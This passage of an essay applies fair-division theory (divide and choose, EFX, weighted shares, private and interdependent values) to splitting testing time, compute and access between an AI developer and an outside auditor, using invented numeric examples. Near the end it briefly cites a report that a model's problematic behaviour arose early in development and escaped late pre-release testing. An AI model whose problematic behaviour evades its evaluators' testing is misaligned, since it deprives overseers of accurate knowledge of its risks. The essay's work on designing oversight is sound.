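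Keeping the number of checks secret also helps. *The Cut-and-Choose Game and Its Application to Cryptographic Protocols* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2016) studies a method in which one party builds many copies of an encrypted program. A checker inspects some of them at random, runs the rest and accepts the majority answer. If the builder knows how many copies the checker will run, it can make just enough bad ones to form a majority. In the paper's solution, the checker picks the number at random and reveals it only after the builder has committed to all the copies. When running a copy takes 100 times the resources of checking one, the paper's best strategy is to prepare 514 copies, check almost all of them and usually run only 13. An auditor could also keep its number of checks secret, but it probably wouldn't have time to check nearly everything, since skilled people need a long time to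 read training records.

The formula assumes that the developer fixes the batches before it knows which ones the auditor will open, and that the auditor can recognise a bad batch. It also covers only the batches the developer submits. If the developer leaves a training run out of the records, sampling those records will not reveal it, so the auditor needs a separate way to find out how many runs there were.

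A developer and an auditor could use an inspection alongside a division. For example, the auditor could test whether a random sample of the chips in a pile runs as fast as the developer promised. This would check the developer's description of the pile, but the two sides would still need another way to decide how many chips each should get.

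## Budgets with indivisible parts, minimum useful amounts and unequal shares

The guarantee of half the pool assumes, among other things, that the pool is divisible, that valuations are additive and that the parties have equal entitlements. All three assumptions can fail in an AI audit. Indivisible parts may only weaken the guarantee, but a test that needs a minimum amount of time can reduce it to zero.

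### Parts that cannot be split

A developer can share a checkpoint or keep it confidential, but half a checkpoint is useless. Employee-level access is also hard to split, because an auditor who has it for one day can usually read the company's internal messages from earlier days too. If one such part makes up most of the pool, the divider can't make two equal piles.

Researchers use two weaker standards for items like these. A division is *EFX*, short for "envy-free up to any good", if neither party would envy the other's pile after any single item was removed from it. The removal is hypothetical and only measures how serious the envy is. A party's *maximin share* is the most it can secure by dividing the items itself and receiving the worse pile. With a fully divisible pool and an additive valuation, that share is 50 points.

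Plaut and Roughgarden (2017) proved in *Almost Envy-Freeness with General Valuations* that two parties can always reach an EFX division with a version of divide and choose. The valuations only have to be *monotone*, meaning that adding an item never makes a pile worse, and need not be additive. From all possible splits, the divider picks the one whose worse pile it values most. If several splits tie, it picks one whose worse pile contains the most items. The chooser then takes the pile it prefers, so it has no envy.

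If the divider is left with the worse pile, removing any single item from the better pile would end its envy. Suppose instead that the divider could remove some item from the better pile and still prefer that pile. Moving the item to the worse pile would leave that pile with one more item and at least as much value as before, and the other pile would still be worth more than the worse pile was originally. Under the divider's rule, this split would be better than the one it picked, which is impossible. The divider also gets at least its maximin share, as Birmpas, Ezra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fair Division with Interdependent Values*.

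A variation on the invented example has three items that the parties can't split. The developer values keeping the first two because that protects its secrets.

| Indivisible item (invented example) | Points to the developer | Points to the auditor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Employee-level access | 45 | 40 |
| An early checkpoint | 35 | 35 |
| A reserved server | 20 | 25 |

If the developer divides, its best option is to put the access in one pile and the checkpoint and server in the other. It values these piles at 45 and 55, so its maximin share is 45. The auditor values them at 40 and 60 and takes the checkpoint and server. The developer envies the auditor, but the division is EFX because removing either item from the auditor's pile would end the envy. The developer values the checkpoint alone at 35 and the server alone at 20, both less than the 45 it keeps.

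A different split would fail the test. Suppose the developer puts the checkpoint in one pile and the access and server in the other, and the auditor takes the second pile. The developer values its own pile at 35 points and the auditor's at 65. Without the server, the auditor's pile would still be worth 45 points to the developer, so the developer would still envy the auditor.

If the auditor divides, it makes the same two piles as the developer did. The developer takes the checkpoint and server, and the auditor gets the access, which it values at 40 points, compared with the 60 it got as chooser. Being the divider is riskier here than with a divisible pool, where an even split would have secured 50.

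EFX can also be a very weak guarantee. If employee-level access were the only item in the pool, one party would get it and the other would get nothing, yet the division would still be EFX because removing the only item leaves an empty pile. The auditor's maximin share would be zero, which makes it much clearer that the auditor could get nothing.

A few divisible parts can solve this problem. If the parties could split the server's time, the developer could put three quarters of it with the checkpoint and one quarter with the access. It would then value the piles at 35 + 15 = 50 and 45 + 5 = 50. With additive valuations, the divider can make two piles it values equally whenever the divisible parts are worth at least as much to it as the difference in value between the two piles of indivisible items. A pool with plenty of credits and chip time will often meet this condition.

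The divider may also have many splits to compare, since the number rises from four with three items to 524,288 with 20. Plaut and Roughgarden proved that for some non-additive valuations, finding an EFX division takes a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of items. That shouldn't matter for an audit with a few large items.

With a second auditor, there would be three parties, and an EFX division might not exist. In *EFX Need Not Exist*, Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026) constructed a case with three parties and eight items in which no division is EFX. They first found such a case using software that solves logical formulas, then wrote a proof that people can check by hand. With three parties and seven items or fewer, an EFX division always exists.

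### A test that needs ten unbroken days

Time is easy to split, but the pieces may be too short to use. Suppose the auditor has one test to run, which needs ten unbroken days with the model, and the pool is just the fourteen days before release. If the developer offers two piles of seven days, the auditor values both at zero. It doesn't envy the developer, because the developer's seven days would be just as useless to it. The division is therefore envy-free, but it isn't proportional, since the auditor gets none of the 100 points it assigns to the whole pool.

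Becoming the divider would not help the auditor much. Two piles can't both contain ten of the fourteen days, so the auditor's maximin share is zero. It could offer a pile of ten days and a pile of four, but a developer that wanted time with the model would probably take the ten. An even split would leave enough time for the test only if the window lasted at least 20 days.

Caragiannis, Lai and Procaccia, in *Towards More Expressive Cake Cutting*, studied this problem in general. In their model, a party can use only certain stretches of the cake, values them evenly, and gets nothing from a piece shorter than some minimum. They found a procedure for two parties that is envy-free and gives each party at least

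1/2 − (minimum useful length) / (total length the party can use)

of the cake's value. No procedure can promise to subtract a smaller multiple of the minimum in every case.

For an auditor that could use all fourteen days, this guarantee is seven days minus the minimum. It is four days if the test needs three unbroken days, and nothing if the test needs seven or more. The auditor may do better. If it can use every day, splitting the period in the middle gives it seven unbroken days, which is enough for the three-day test. The guarantee is lower because it also has to cover cases such as an auditor whose usable days come in separate blocks.

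Ordinary divide and choose can fail in those cases because a pile's value may jump as the marker moves along the line. For example, suppose a divider can use one block of five days and a later block of two, but needs at least two days at a time. A cut three days into the first block leaves three useful days on one side and four on the other. If the cut is slightly later, the rest of the first block is too short to use, which leaves just over three useful days on one side and two on the other. No single cut makes the sides equal. The procedure that Caragiannis and colleagues propose deals with such jumps by discarding part of what is being divided, but it requires both parties to report their full valuations, which a developer and an auditor may not want to do.

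### Resources that are useful only together

The chooser is guaranteed at least half the value of the whole budget whenever the two piles, valued separately, add up to at least that value. Some non-additive values also meet this condition, as when either pile would let the auditor run most of the same tests.

The difficulty comes from complements, which are resources that are worth more together than apart, such as inference credits and days with the model. Suppose the auditor needs the two in a fixed proportion. If a pile contains a fraction *x* of the days and a fraction *y* of the credits, the auditor values it at 100 × min(*x*, *y*), because whichever runs out first stops the work. The other pile is worth 100 × (1 − max(*x*, *y*)). Together they are worth

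100 × (1 − |*x* − *y*|).

The auditor can be sure of only half this amount. If one pile has 80% of the days and 30% of the credits, the auditor values it at 30 points and the other at 20. If one pile has all the days and the other has all the credits, both are worth nothing to the auditor. A developer could make piles like these without meaning harm, since it may care little about credits and use them just to even out the piles.

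The parties can solve this problem by bundling the complements before the division. They could make fourteen packages, each with one day of access and one fourteenth of the credits. Then *x* always equals *y*, the two piles are worth 100 points together, and the auditor is guaranteed at least 50.

But bundling too much prevents useful trades. In the original invented example, a good division gives the auditor 75 points and the developer 70. If the parties instead bundled the whole pool into identical packages, each would get 50. They should therefore bundle only the resources that are useful only together.

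Daily packages also don't help with a test that needs ten unbroken days, because seven packages contain only seven days. For that test, the parties could agree to keep days 1 to 10 and all the credits together as one item. At the developer's values in the original example, the ten days are worth 20 + (3/7 × 40) = 37.1 points and the credits 10, or 47.1 in total. The developer can add about a tenth of the accelerator-hours, worth 2.9 points, to make a pile worth 50. The last four days and the remaining accelerator-hours make up the other pile, also worth 50. The auditor can then choose the first pile and run its test, and the developer gets the same 50 points as with any other even split. This works only because the pool contains something besides time and the developer knows about the ten-day minimum.

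### Unequal shares

So far each party has had an equal right to the pool. If the auditor is entitled to only one fifth, the developer can make five portions that it values equally. The auditor takes the one it likes best, and the developer keeps the other four. With the original values, the portions might look like this.

| Portion (invented example) | Points to the developer | Points to the auditor |
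|---|---:|---:|
| First week | 20 | 40 |
| First half of the second week | 20 | 7.5 |
| Second half of the second week | 20 | 7.5 |
| Credits and one third of the accelerator-hours | 20 | 38.3 |
| Two thirds of the accelerator-hours | 20 | 6.7 |

The auditor takes the first week, which it values at 40 points, twice its entitlement. The developer keeps 80 points, exactly its own entitlement.

The usual test for envy would not work here because the developer is supposed to get more. In *Weighted Envy-Freeness in Indivisible Item Allocation*, Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues (2019) divide the value of each pile by the entitlement of the party that holds it. A party has weighted envy if it still values the other's pile more than its own after this adjustment.

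The five-portion procedure never leaves either party with weighted envy if both valuations are additive. Let the entitlements be 1 for the auditor and 4 for the developer, and let *x* be the value of the auditor's favourite portion to the auditor. The five portions are worth 100 points to it in total, so *x* is at least 20. The other four are worth 100 − *x*, which is at most 80. Therefore

*x* / 1 ≥ 20 ≥ (100 − *x*) / 4,

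and the auditor has no weighted envy. The developer values its own pile at 80 and the auditor's at 20. Since 80 / 4 = 20 / 1, it has none either.

The same idea works for other ratios. An auditor entitled to two fifths takes its two favourite portions out of five. The parties can also switch roles. For a one-fifth share, the auditor makes five portions that it values equally and the developer takes its favourite four. The auditor then gets exactly 20 points, so it would still rather be the chooser.

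If the ratio is 1 to 99, the developer would have to make 100 portions, which could take 99 cuts, according to *Cake-Cutting with Different Entitlements* (Segal-Halevi, 2018). Segal-Halevi warns that many disconnected intervals of time in a shared holiday home would be "practically useless". But two cuts are always enough to give each of two parties the share it is entitled to, and a party entitled to one fifth or one hundredth can receive its share as a single unbroken piece.

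The parties can also reach a division with far fewer questions. In *The complexity of cake cutting with unequal shares*, Cseh and Fleiner (2017) describe a procedure in which the party with the smaller claim cuts the pool roughly in half. If the claims are 1 for the auditor and 99 for the developer, the auditor makes two piles that it values equally, and the developer takes one. The developer is now due 49 parts in 50 of what is left, so the auditor cuts the remainder in half, and they repeat the process. For claims of *d*₁ and *d*₂, the procedure takes at most 2⌈log₂(*d*₁ + *d*₂)⌉ questions, which is 14 for 1 to 99. Cseh and Fleiner consider only whether each party gets its proportional share, but for two parties with additive valuations, a proportional division also rules out weighted envy.

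A share this small may still be useless, because one hundredth of fourteen days is less than three and a half hours, too short for many tests. Even a one-fifth entitlement would not cover the ten-day test, because the developer values those ten days at 37.1 points, which is more than the 20 points the portion is worth.

Indivisible items make small claims harder to satisfy. Suppose the pool consists of ten identical servers that the parties can't share, and the auditor is entitled to one hundredth of the pool. That is a tenth of a server, so the auditor must get either nothing or at least ten times its entitlement. In *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, Suksompong describes this as an inevitable compromise between protecting those with small claims from getting nothing and giving those with large claims their full share.

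The EFX guarantee also holds only in part. *Almost Envy-Free Allocations of Indivisible Goods or Chores with Entitlements* (Hajiaghayi, Springer and Yami, 2023) proves that a weighted version holds when one claim is a whole-number multiple of the other and valuations are additive. If the auditor's claim is 1 and the developer's is 4, the developer makes five bundles by taking the items from most to least valuable and adding each to the bundle worth least so far. The auditor then picks one bundle. For other ratios, a suitable division may not exist. The paper gives a counterexample with two parties and four items, where the claims are about 44% and 56%.

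### What share should the auditor get?

The entitlements are an input to all these results, and no theorem determines what the auditor's should be. An auditor entitled to one fifth has no weighted envy if it values its own pile at 20 points and the developer's at 80, even though it would rather have the developer's pile. If it thinks it deserves half, this calculation gives it no reason to accept one fifth.

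*Weighted Envy-Freeness Revisited* (Liu and Xiao, 2025) offers a fallback that could help when the entitlement is in dispute. It counts a party as free of envy if the party passes either the ordinary test or the weighted one. With claims of 1 and 4, any division that gives the auditor at least 20 points and the developer at least 50 would be acceptable. This is much easier to satisfy, but the parties still have to settle which of the acceptable divisions to use.

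Chakraborty and colleagues say that entitlements can represent what each party has paid, or other "publicly known and accepted" measures such as eligibility or merit. A developer and an auditor have no such accepted measure, and current law doesn't set one. They could appeal to at least four grounds for dividing the budget.

Setting shares by ownership favours the developer. In one of Segal-Halevi's examples, two partners who own two fifths and three fifths of an estate divide it in those proportions when the partnership ends. The developer owns all of its chips and its model, so on this basis the auditor would be entitled to nothing. The developer's ownership may be a good reason to compensate it for what it gives up, but anyone who thinks a release should depend on outside testing can't consider ownership alone.

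Basing shares on what each side contributes might give the auditor a little more. Chakraborty and colleagues imagine three investors who share the use of a facility according to what each paid to build it. An auditor's share could similarly depend on the money and staff it brings. The best-funded auditors would then receive the most, whether or not they ran the most useful tests. A nonprofit that relies on the developer for its computing, as Transluce does in its pilot with OpenAI, would have a weak claim.

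Dividing the budget by need fits the purpose of an audit better. Hajiaghayi and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 vaccines, where giving each country the same number of doses would ignore differences in population density and medical infrastructure. An auditor could similarly estimate its need from the tests it has to run. But it would have an incentive to exaggerate, and the developer would find the estimate hard to check without a standard set of tests. A fixed percentage could also be too little or too much depending on how large a pool the developer provides, because a ten-day test takes ten days whether the pool contains fourteen days or forty.

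The more harm a model could do, the stronger the case for giving the auditor a larger share. Many of the people who could be harmed are outside both organisations, so the auditor would be claiming resources partly on their behalf. But the parties would have to estimate the risk before the audit, when they know least about it. They could give the auditor a small share at first and increase it if early tests found something worrying, although the developer would then have a reason to hope those tests found nothing.

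These grounds can lead to very different shares, and fair division offers no way to choose among them. Need is the strongest argument for a minimum, but parties who accept it would do better to set that minimum aside before dividing anything. In the example, the auditor would first receive ten unbroken days and enough credits to use them, and the two sides would then divide the rest in the agreed ratio. Negotiation or regulation would have settled the most important part of the budget, and divide and choose would apply only to the remainder.

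## When neither side knows what the other values

Even after the parties agree on a pool and on the share each is due, the divider still has to decide what to put in each pile. The best way to do that depends on how much it knows about the chooser. The usual situation in an audit is one of *private values*, in which each party knows what the piles are worth to itself but not what they are worth to the other. (An auditor may also be unsure of its own values, if the developer knows more about the model than it does, but that is a separate problem.)

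To see how much this ignorance matters, first suppose the divider knows the chooser's values exactly. The parties have equal entitlements and the additive values from the original invented example.

### A developer that knows the auditor's values

The developer wants to keep a pile that it values highly but the auditor doesn't. The auditor will leave a pile only if it values that pile at no more than 50 of its 100 points. The developer should therefore rank the parts by the ratio of its own value to the auditor's, then add them to its own pile from the top of the list until the auditor is indifferent between the two piles.

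| Part (invented example) | Points to the developer | Points to the auditor | Ratio | Share in the developer's pile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accelerator-hours | 30 | 10 | 3.0 | 100% |
| Second week | 40 | 15 | 2.7 | 100% |
| First week | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 62.5% |
| Credits | 10 | 35 | 0.3 | 0% |

The auditor values the accelerator-hours and the second week at 25 points together. Adding 25/40 of the first week, or 62.5%, brings the pile to 50 points for the auditor. The developer values the same pile at 30 + 40 + 12.5 = 82.5 points. The auditor gets the credits and the rest of the first week, which it values at 35 + 15 = 50 points.

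Since an indifferent auditor might take either pile, the developer would probably give up slightly more. If the developer keeps only 62% of the first week, the auditor values the developer's pile at 49.8 points and the other at 50.2. The auditor then has only a weak reason to cooperate, because it would lose just 0.4 points by taking the developer's pile, while the developer would lose 64.8. An auditor that resented the offer might think that was worth it.

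If both parties care only about their own piles, neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues (2013) point out in *An Algorithmic Framework for Strategic Fair Division* that the chooser then gets exactly half of the total by its own valuation, while the divider generally gets more. The division is still proportional and envy-free. In the example it is also Pareto efficient, unlike many of the even splits a developer might make without knowing the auditor's values. No trade could help both sides, because the developer already holds the parts with the highest ratios.

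The auditor doesn't envy the developer's pile, but it may envy the developer's role as divider. With full knowledge of the developer's values, the auditor could have kept the credits, the first week and half of the second week, worth 35 + 40 + 7.5 = 82.5 points to it, and left the developer with 50. Each party would gain 32.5 points by dividing instead of choosing. Nicolò and Yu (2006), in *Strategic Divide and Choose*, use envy of the other party's role to distinguish a fair outcome from a fair procedure.

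Tossing a coin for the role would treat the parties equally, but Nicolò and Yu argue that this isn't a complete solution. The toss is a lottery, so its fairness would depend on how the parties feel about risk, and it could be inefficient if their attitudes to risk differ. In the invented example, each party would get either 82.5 or 50 points, an average of 66.25. Both would do better to agree that the auditor gets the first week and the credits and the developer gets the rest, which gives the auditor 75 points and the developer 70 for certain.

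### A gamble on the wrong values

Full knowledge is a strong assumption. Brânzei and colleagues defend it by arguing that parties can often learn a lot about each other from historical data. A developer could read an auditor's past reports, but it might still not know what the auditor wants to test this time.

Suppose the developer makes the piles described above, but the auditor values the first week at 30 points, the second week at 40, the credits at 20 and the accelerator-hours at 10. It may have decided to concentrate on the model version closest to release. The pile the developer wanted to keep is worth 18.75 + 40 + 10 = 68.75 points to the auditor, so the auditor takes it. The developer is left with the credits and 37.5% of the first week, which it values at 10 + 7.5 = 17.5 points.

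The developer values the auditor's pile at 82.5 points. Ianovski warns that a divider with imperfect knowledge can end up envying the chooser in this way. The result is also wasteful, because divide and choose has no stage for trading. If the auditor could give the developer the accelerator-hours in exchange for the credits, the auditor would have 78.75 points and the developer 37.5.

An even division would have secured the developer 50 points. By gambling, it gave up its own guarantee but not the auditor's.

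The gamble may nevertheless be reasonable. Let *v* be the developer's value for the pile it prefers, and let *P* be the chance that the auditor takes that pile. On average, the developer gets

(1 − *P*) × *v* + *P* × (100 − *v*) = 50 + (1 − 2*P*)(*v* − 50).

An uneven division therefore gives the developer more points on average than an even one whenever the auditor is more likely than not to leave the developer its preferred pile. If the developer considers only the two sets of auditor values above, an uneven division gives it more than 50 points on average when it is more than 50% sure of the first set.

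The developer can do better, though, by trying to keep just the accelerator-hours and the second week, which it values at 70 points. An auditor with the first set of values would value this pile at 25 points, and one with the second set would value it at 50, so neither would prefer it to the other pile. (The developer could add a little to the other pile to avoid a tie.) Trying for 82.5 points is better on average only if 82.5*p* + 17.5(1 − *p*) is more than 70, where *p* is the probability that the first set is correct, so the developer would have to be more than 81% sure of that set. Even rough knowledge of the auditor's values can be worth 20 points to the developer without any gamble, as long as the auditor's actual values are among the possibilities it has considered.

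### Dividing with only estimates

A developer would rarely be able to narrow the auditor's values down to two possibilities. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2022), in *Playing Divide-and-Choose Given Uncertain Preferences*, study what a divider should do when it has only estimates. In their Bayesian model, each party assigns probabilities to what it doesn't know and picks the option with the best expected result.

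1. Each party learns what every good is worth to itself. It doesn't see the other's values, but both know the probability distributions they come from.
2. The divider decides what fraction of each good to put in pile 1, and puts the rest in pile 2.
3. The chooser takes the pile it values more.

Pile 1 is the one the divider hopes to keep. Values are additive, and each party cares only about its average result, except where the paper considers risk aversion.

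The chooser is still sure of at least half of its total value, but the divider can count on half only in expectation. The divider could guarantee itself exactly half by putting half of every good in each pile, so it will divide them differently only if it expects to get at least half on average. That division can still turn out badly, as the failed gamble did. The expected value also depends on the divider's own probabilities, so a developer that is wrong about what auditors usually want may get less than half even on average.

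Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser prove that a divider can often expect more than half even if its estimates are poor. Suppose the chooser's value for each good follows a continuous distribution symmetric around its average, and that these averages and the divider's own values are all positive. The divider can expect more than half unless the ratio of its own value to the chooser's average value is the same for every good. To do this, it can start with two identical piles, then move a little of a high-ratio good into pile 1 and a little of a low-ratio good into pile 2.

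In the invented example, suppose the developer still estimates the auditor's values at 40, 15, 35 and 10, but each estimate has an independent, normally distributed (bell-curve) error. If the developer makes the same piles as it would with full knowledge, the auditor is equally likely to prefer either one. The developer then gets 82.5 points half the time and 17.5 the other half, an average of 50, so even small errors remove the whole expected gain.

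To avoid this, the developer has to make the other pile more attractive. The table shows its best division for two sizes of error, measured by the standard deviation, beside the case of full knowledge. (With independent errors, the auditor's values may not add up to exactly 100, but only the comparison between the piles affects its choice.)

| Error in each estimate (invented example) | Share of first week in the developer's pile | Developer's value for its pile | Chance that the auditor takes it | Developer's average result | Auditor's expected value for the other pile |
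|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 62.5% | 82.5 | 0% | 82.5 | 50 |
| 5 points | 40% | 78 | 2% | 76.9 | 59 |
| 10 points | 25% | 75 | 5% | 72.6 | 65 |

In each case the developer also keeps the second week and the accelerator-hours. The developer loses a few points because of its uncertainty, but the auditor gains more, because the developer has to offer it a better pile. An auditor that expects to choose therefore has good reason to keep its test plan confidential until after the division.

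### Why the divider spreads goods over both piles

A divider that knows the chooser's values never needs to split more than one good. If it is uncertain about those values, it may do better to split nearly all the goods. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser compare this to an investor who buys many different shares to reduce risk. The divider's risk is that the chooser will take pile 1.

Suppose two of the goods are each equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 to the chooser. If the divider puts one in each pile, there is a 25% chance that the good in pile 1 is worth more to the chooser than the one in pile 2. If the divider instead puts half of each good in each pile, the goods add the same value to both piles and can't affect the choice.

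In a larger example, the divider values six goods at 9.8, 9.9, 10, 10.1, 10.2 and 15. The chooser's value for each averages 10, with a standard deviation of 1. The best division puts the most valuable good entirely in pile 1 and splits all five others, with the larger part of each in pile 2. The chooser then has about an 8% chance of taking pile 1. If the divider split only one good but kept the same expected difference between the piles, the chance would be about 25%.

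The developer in the invented example has less reason to do this because its ratios are so far apart that, even with an error of 10 points, it does best to split only the first week. Spreading is more useful when the two sides are likely to want similar amounts of most things. It also reduces the chance that an auditor that needs both days and credits will get only one.

The divider should never split every good if it can expect more than half. Suppose pile 1 has 60% of one good and 45% of another, which is 10 points above half and 5 points below it. The divider could double both differences, to 70% and 40%, without changing which pile the chooser prefers. That would also double the difference between the piles' values to the divider, making the pile it hopes to keep more valuable. It can keep increasing the differences until one good is entirely in one pile.

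There is no simple rule for deciding which goods to split. Ranking them by ratio works with full knowledge, but can give the wrong answer here even if the chooser's values are equally uncertain for every good. Some problems have several quite different solutions that look good. In one of the paper's examples, a divider values three goods at 11, 9 and 1. It expects the chooser to value each at about 100, but is very unsure about the third. It can split the third good evenly, so that only the goods it has good estimates for affect the chooser's decision. The chooser then has only a 1.5% chance of preferring pile 1, the pile the divider wants, and the divider gets about 11 points on average. The divider can instead put all of the third good in pile 2 to tempt the chooser, and keep more of the other two. This raises the chance that the chooser takes pile 1 to 21%, but also raises the divider's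 average to about 12. Any strategy between these two is worse than either.

Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser give a method for finding the best division, or one very close to it. A computer sets a limit on the chance that the chooser takes pile 1, finds the best division within that limit, and repeats this for many other limits. The method is fast with normal distributions, so a developer or an auditor could easily run it. Estimating the probabilities accurately enough to justify such a careful calculation would be much harder.

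### Similar values and aversion to risk

The two sides' values may be *correlated*, meaning that one party's value for a good is a clue to the other's. For example, both a developer and an auditor might value the second week because the model is then closest to the version the public will use. A developer that values that week at 40 points should be wary of estimating the auditor's value at only 15. In the failed gamble, the auditor's true value was also 40.

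Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser test this with the same six goods. They treat each value as the sum of a public part, shared by both parties, and a private part. When the public part accounts for half of the variation, the chooser is twice as likely to take pile 1 as with no correlation. As the public part grows further, that chance approaches 50%. The divider accepts this because it also makes the piles more equal by splitting the five less valuable goods more evenly. It then loses less if the chooser takes the pile the divider prefers.

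Correlation between the two sides' values doesn't always hurt the divider. If the divider can work out the chooser's values exactly from its own, and the two sides want different things, it can take the whole gain from those differences, even with only two goods. If the two sides always have identical values, each gets half.

In these cases each party still knows its own values. Morgan (2004), in *Dissolving a partnership (un)fairly*, finds that the rule systematically favours the chooser when the assets have a common value that neither partner fully knows.

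A divider may also care about more than its average result. Losing the second week might hurt a developer with a fixed release date much more than a similar gain would help. For divisible goods with no negative values, Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser prove that a risk-averse divider never accepts a higher chance of losing pile 1 than a risk-neutral divider does. In one example, the best division for a risk-neutral divider carries a 30% chance of losing pile 1. If the divider's benefit grows only with the square root of its pile's value, the best division carries a 4% chance. In another example, the risk-averse divider also splits more goods, and splits them more evenly.

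Under the same square-root rule, the developer in the invented example would have to be more than 85% sure of the auditor's values, instead of 81%, before it gave up a certain 70 points to try for 82.5. If it wanted to avoid every risk and had no reliable information, it would divide evenly.

Indivisible goods can reverse this effect. The parties could assign such a good by lottery after the chooser has picked a pile, but the lottery is itself a risk. In one of the paper's examples, the first good is worth 4 to both parties. The second is worth 16 to the divider and either 1 or 12 to the chooser, with equal probability. The divider could give pile 1 a two-thirds chance of the second good and put everything else in pile 2, knowing that the chooser would take pile 2. If the divider is risk-averse and values each result at its square root, this gives it an average of 2/3 × 4 = 2.67. If it puts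 the goods in separate piles, it has an even chance of getting either one, for an average of (2 + 4)/2 = 3. The divider therefore prefers separate piles, even though it doesn't know which one the chooser will take.

### Why the number of goods matters

Dividing is the better role when the parties know each other's values, but when values are private, the better role depends partly on how many goods there are. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser calculate the results when each party's value for each good is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of all the other values.

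| Values between 0 and 1 | Divider's average per good | Chooser's average per good |
|---|---:|---:|
| Half of the average total | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two goods | 0.264 | 0.381 |
| Very many goods | 0.375 | 0.25 |

With two goods, the divider puts all of its less valuable good in pile 2 and a fraction *p* of its favourite in pile 1. If the chooser values these at *y* and *x*, it takes pile 1 only when *px* is more than (1 − *p*)*x* + *y*, which means that *y*/*x* has to be less than 2*p* − 1. The chance of this is *p* − 1/2. The divider's best fraction is then

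*p* = (3 + *r*) / 4,

where *r* is its value for the less valuable good divided by its value for its favourite.

For example, a divider that values the goods at 0.8 and 0.4 has *r* = 0.5, so it puts 87.5% of its favourite in pile 1 and values the piles at 0.7 and 0.5. The chooser takes pile 1 with probability 37.5%, so the divider gets an average of 0.625 × 0.7 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.625, only slightly more than the 0.6 it would get from an even split. The chooser does much better on average. If its favourite is not the divider's, it gets all of that good and a little of the other.

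With very many goods, the divider can put nearly half of them in pile 1, picking the ones it values most. The chooser's likes and dislikes mostly cancel out over so many goods, so it almost always takes pile 2, which has slightly more goods, leaving pile 1 to the divider. The goods in the divider's top half are worth 0.75 each to it on average, or 0.375 averaged over all the goods. To the chooser, pile 2 is a typical selection of about half the goods, worth 0.25 averaged over all the goods. With 100 goods, the divider puts about 45 in pile 1 and 55 in pile 2, and the chooser takes pile 1 only 4% of the time.

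Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser ran a simulation in which all values followed a normal distribution with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The chooser did better when there were fewer than about 15 goods, and the divider did better when there were more. This threshold depends on the distribution. If a good is usually worth 1 but has a 1% chance of being worth 300, the divider already has the advantage with three goods.

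The chooser can have the advantage even when the list is long. Suppose the divider has no use for 90% of the goods, while the chooser places some value on nearly all of them. The divider puts the few it wants in pile 1 and the rest in pile 2, and the chooser gets about 0.45 per good. As divider, it would have got only 0.375. An auditor would be in this position as chooser if the developer cared about only a handful of items.

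The extreme case of a short list is one item that the parties can't split. Business partners sometimes settle who keeps their firm with a version of divide and choose that lawyers call a Texas shootout. One partner names a price, and the other must either buy or sell at that price. Van Essen and Wooders explain in *Symmetric Divide-and-Choose* (2024) that this favours the chooser when values are private. The divider can name half of what the firm is worth to it and be sure of getting that much, but a riskier price may do better on average. If the partners' values are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a divider with value *x* should name a price of *x*/4 + 1/8. If *x* is 0.8, this is 0.325 instead of the safe 0.4. The divider will probably get to buy at this lower price, but it may have to sell for less than half of what the firm is worth to it.

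*The Texas Shootout under Uncertainty* (2022) studies a partner that can't settle on one probability distribution for the other's value, and so judges each role by the worst distribution it considers possible. The paper concludes that such a partner still never prefers to be the divider, provided it is not otherwise risk-averse.

### What this means for an audit pool

The pool in the invented example has only four parts, so if neither side knew much about the other, both would probably prefer to be the chooser. The divider could have the advantage if the pool contained dozens of checkpoints, sets of training records and hours with particular engineers.

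But the parties can't create this advantage by simply adding lines to the list. Breaking the second week into seven equally valuable days changes nothing, because the divider could already split the week anywhere. The result for long lists depends on the chooser's values varying independently from one good to the next. An auditor that wants one day of the second week probably wants the others too, so the developer's uncertainty about them doesn't cancel out. For the same reason, forty items that all serve the same test may behave more like one good than forty separate ones.

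How the parties group the items affects how much each side gains. If the developer both writes the list and divides the pool, it benefits from listing items that different auditors would value differently. The auditor could ask to divide the pool instead, or to bundle some of the items. Bundling would limit how far the developer can divide the pool in its own favour, but it would also prevent some useful trades.

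An auditor that can pick its role is safer choosing than dividing. As divider, it might be tempted to gamble for more than half, and a failed gamble like the developer's would leave it with 17.5% of the pool's value. The people relying on the audit would bear part of the loss.

The auditor gains less from choosing as the developer learns more about it, whether from its published work or from earlier rounds of the same audit. Auditors publish their methods so that outsiders can judge their findings, but this also helps a developer predict what the auditor will want. A well-informed developer can hold the auditor to 50 points, but no lower as long as the auditor knows its own values.

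## When the developer knows better than the auditor what a share is worth

An auditor may not know what each pile is worth to it, because a test's usefulness depends on what is wrong with the model, and the developer may already have some idea of that. Values are *interdependent* when a pile's value to one party depends partly on facts that only the other knows.

Economists first studied such values in auctions. As Birmpas and colleagues explain, the value of a piece of land to an oil company depends on how much oil lies underneath, and rival bidders may have different information about that. In an audit, the developer has most of the information. Anthropic says it admits outside evaluators to narrow the gap between their understanding of its systems and its own.

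Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from a company's internal use of a model, or depend on how well the company monitors it. An auditor that knew as much as the developer about a particular model's risks might trade days with the finished version for early checkpoints or internal logs.

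The auditor may also have learned things, for example from testing other companies' models, that would change how much the developer values a share. But the developer has usually spent far longer working with its own model.

### Envy by belief and envy by fact

When values are interdependent, "envy-free" can mean two things. An auditor has *belief-based envy* if it would prefer the other pile given what it believes when it chooses. It has *fact-based envy* if it would prefer the other pile after also learning everything the developer knows. The auditor can always avoid belief-based envy by taking the pile it thinks is better, but it may still have fact-based envy.

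In the earlier example, a developer that knows the auditor's estimates puts the credits and 37.5% of the first week in one pile. The auditor thinks the two piles are worth the same, so it takes that one if the developer adds a tiny amount to it.

Suppose the developer knows the model has a problem that shows up only after fine-tuning. Accelerator-hours are then worth far more to the auditor than it thinks, and everything else is worth less.

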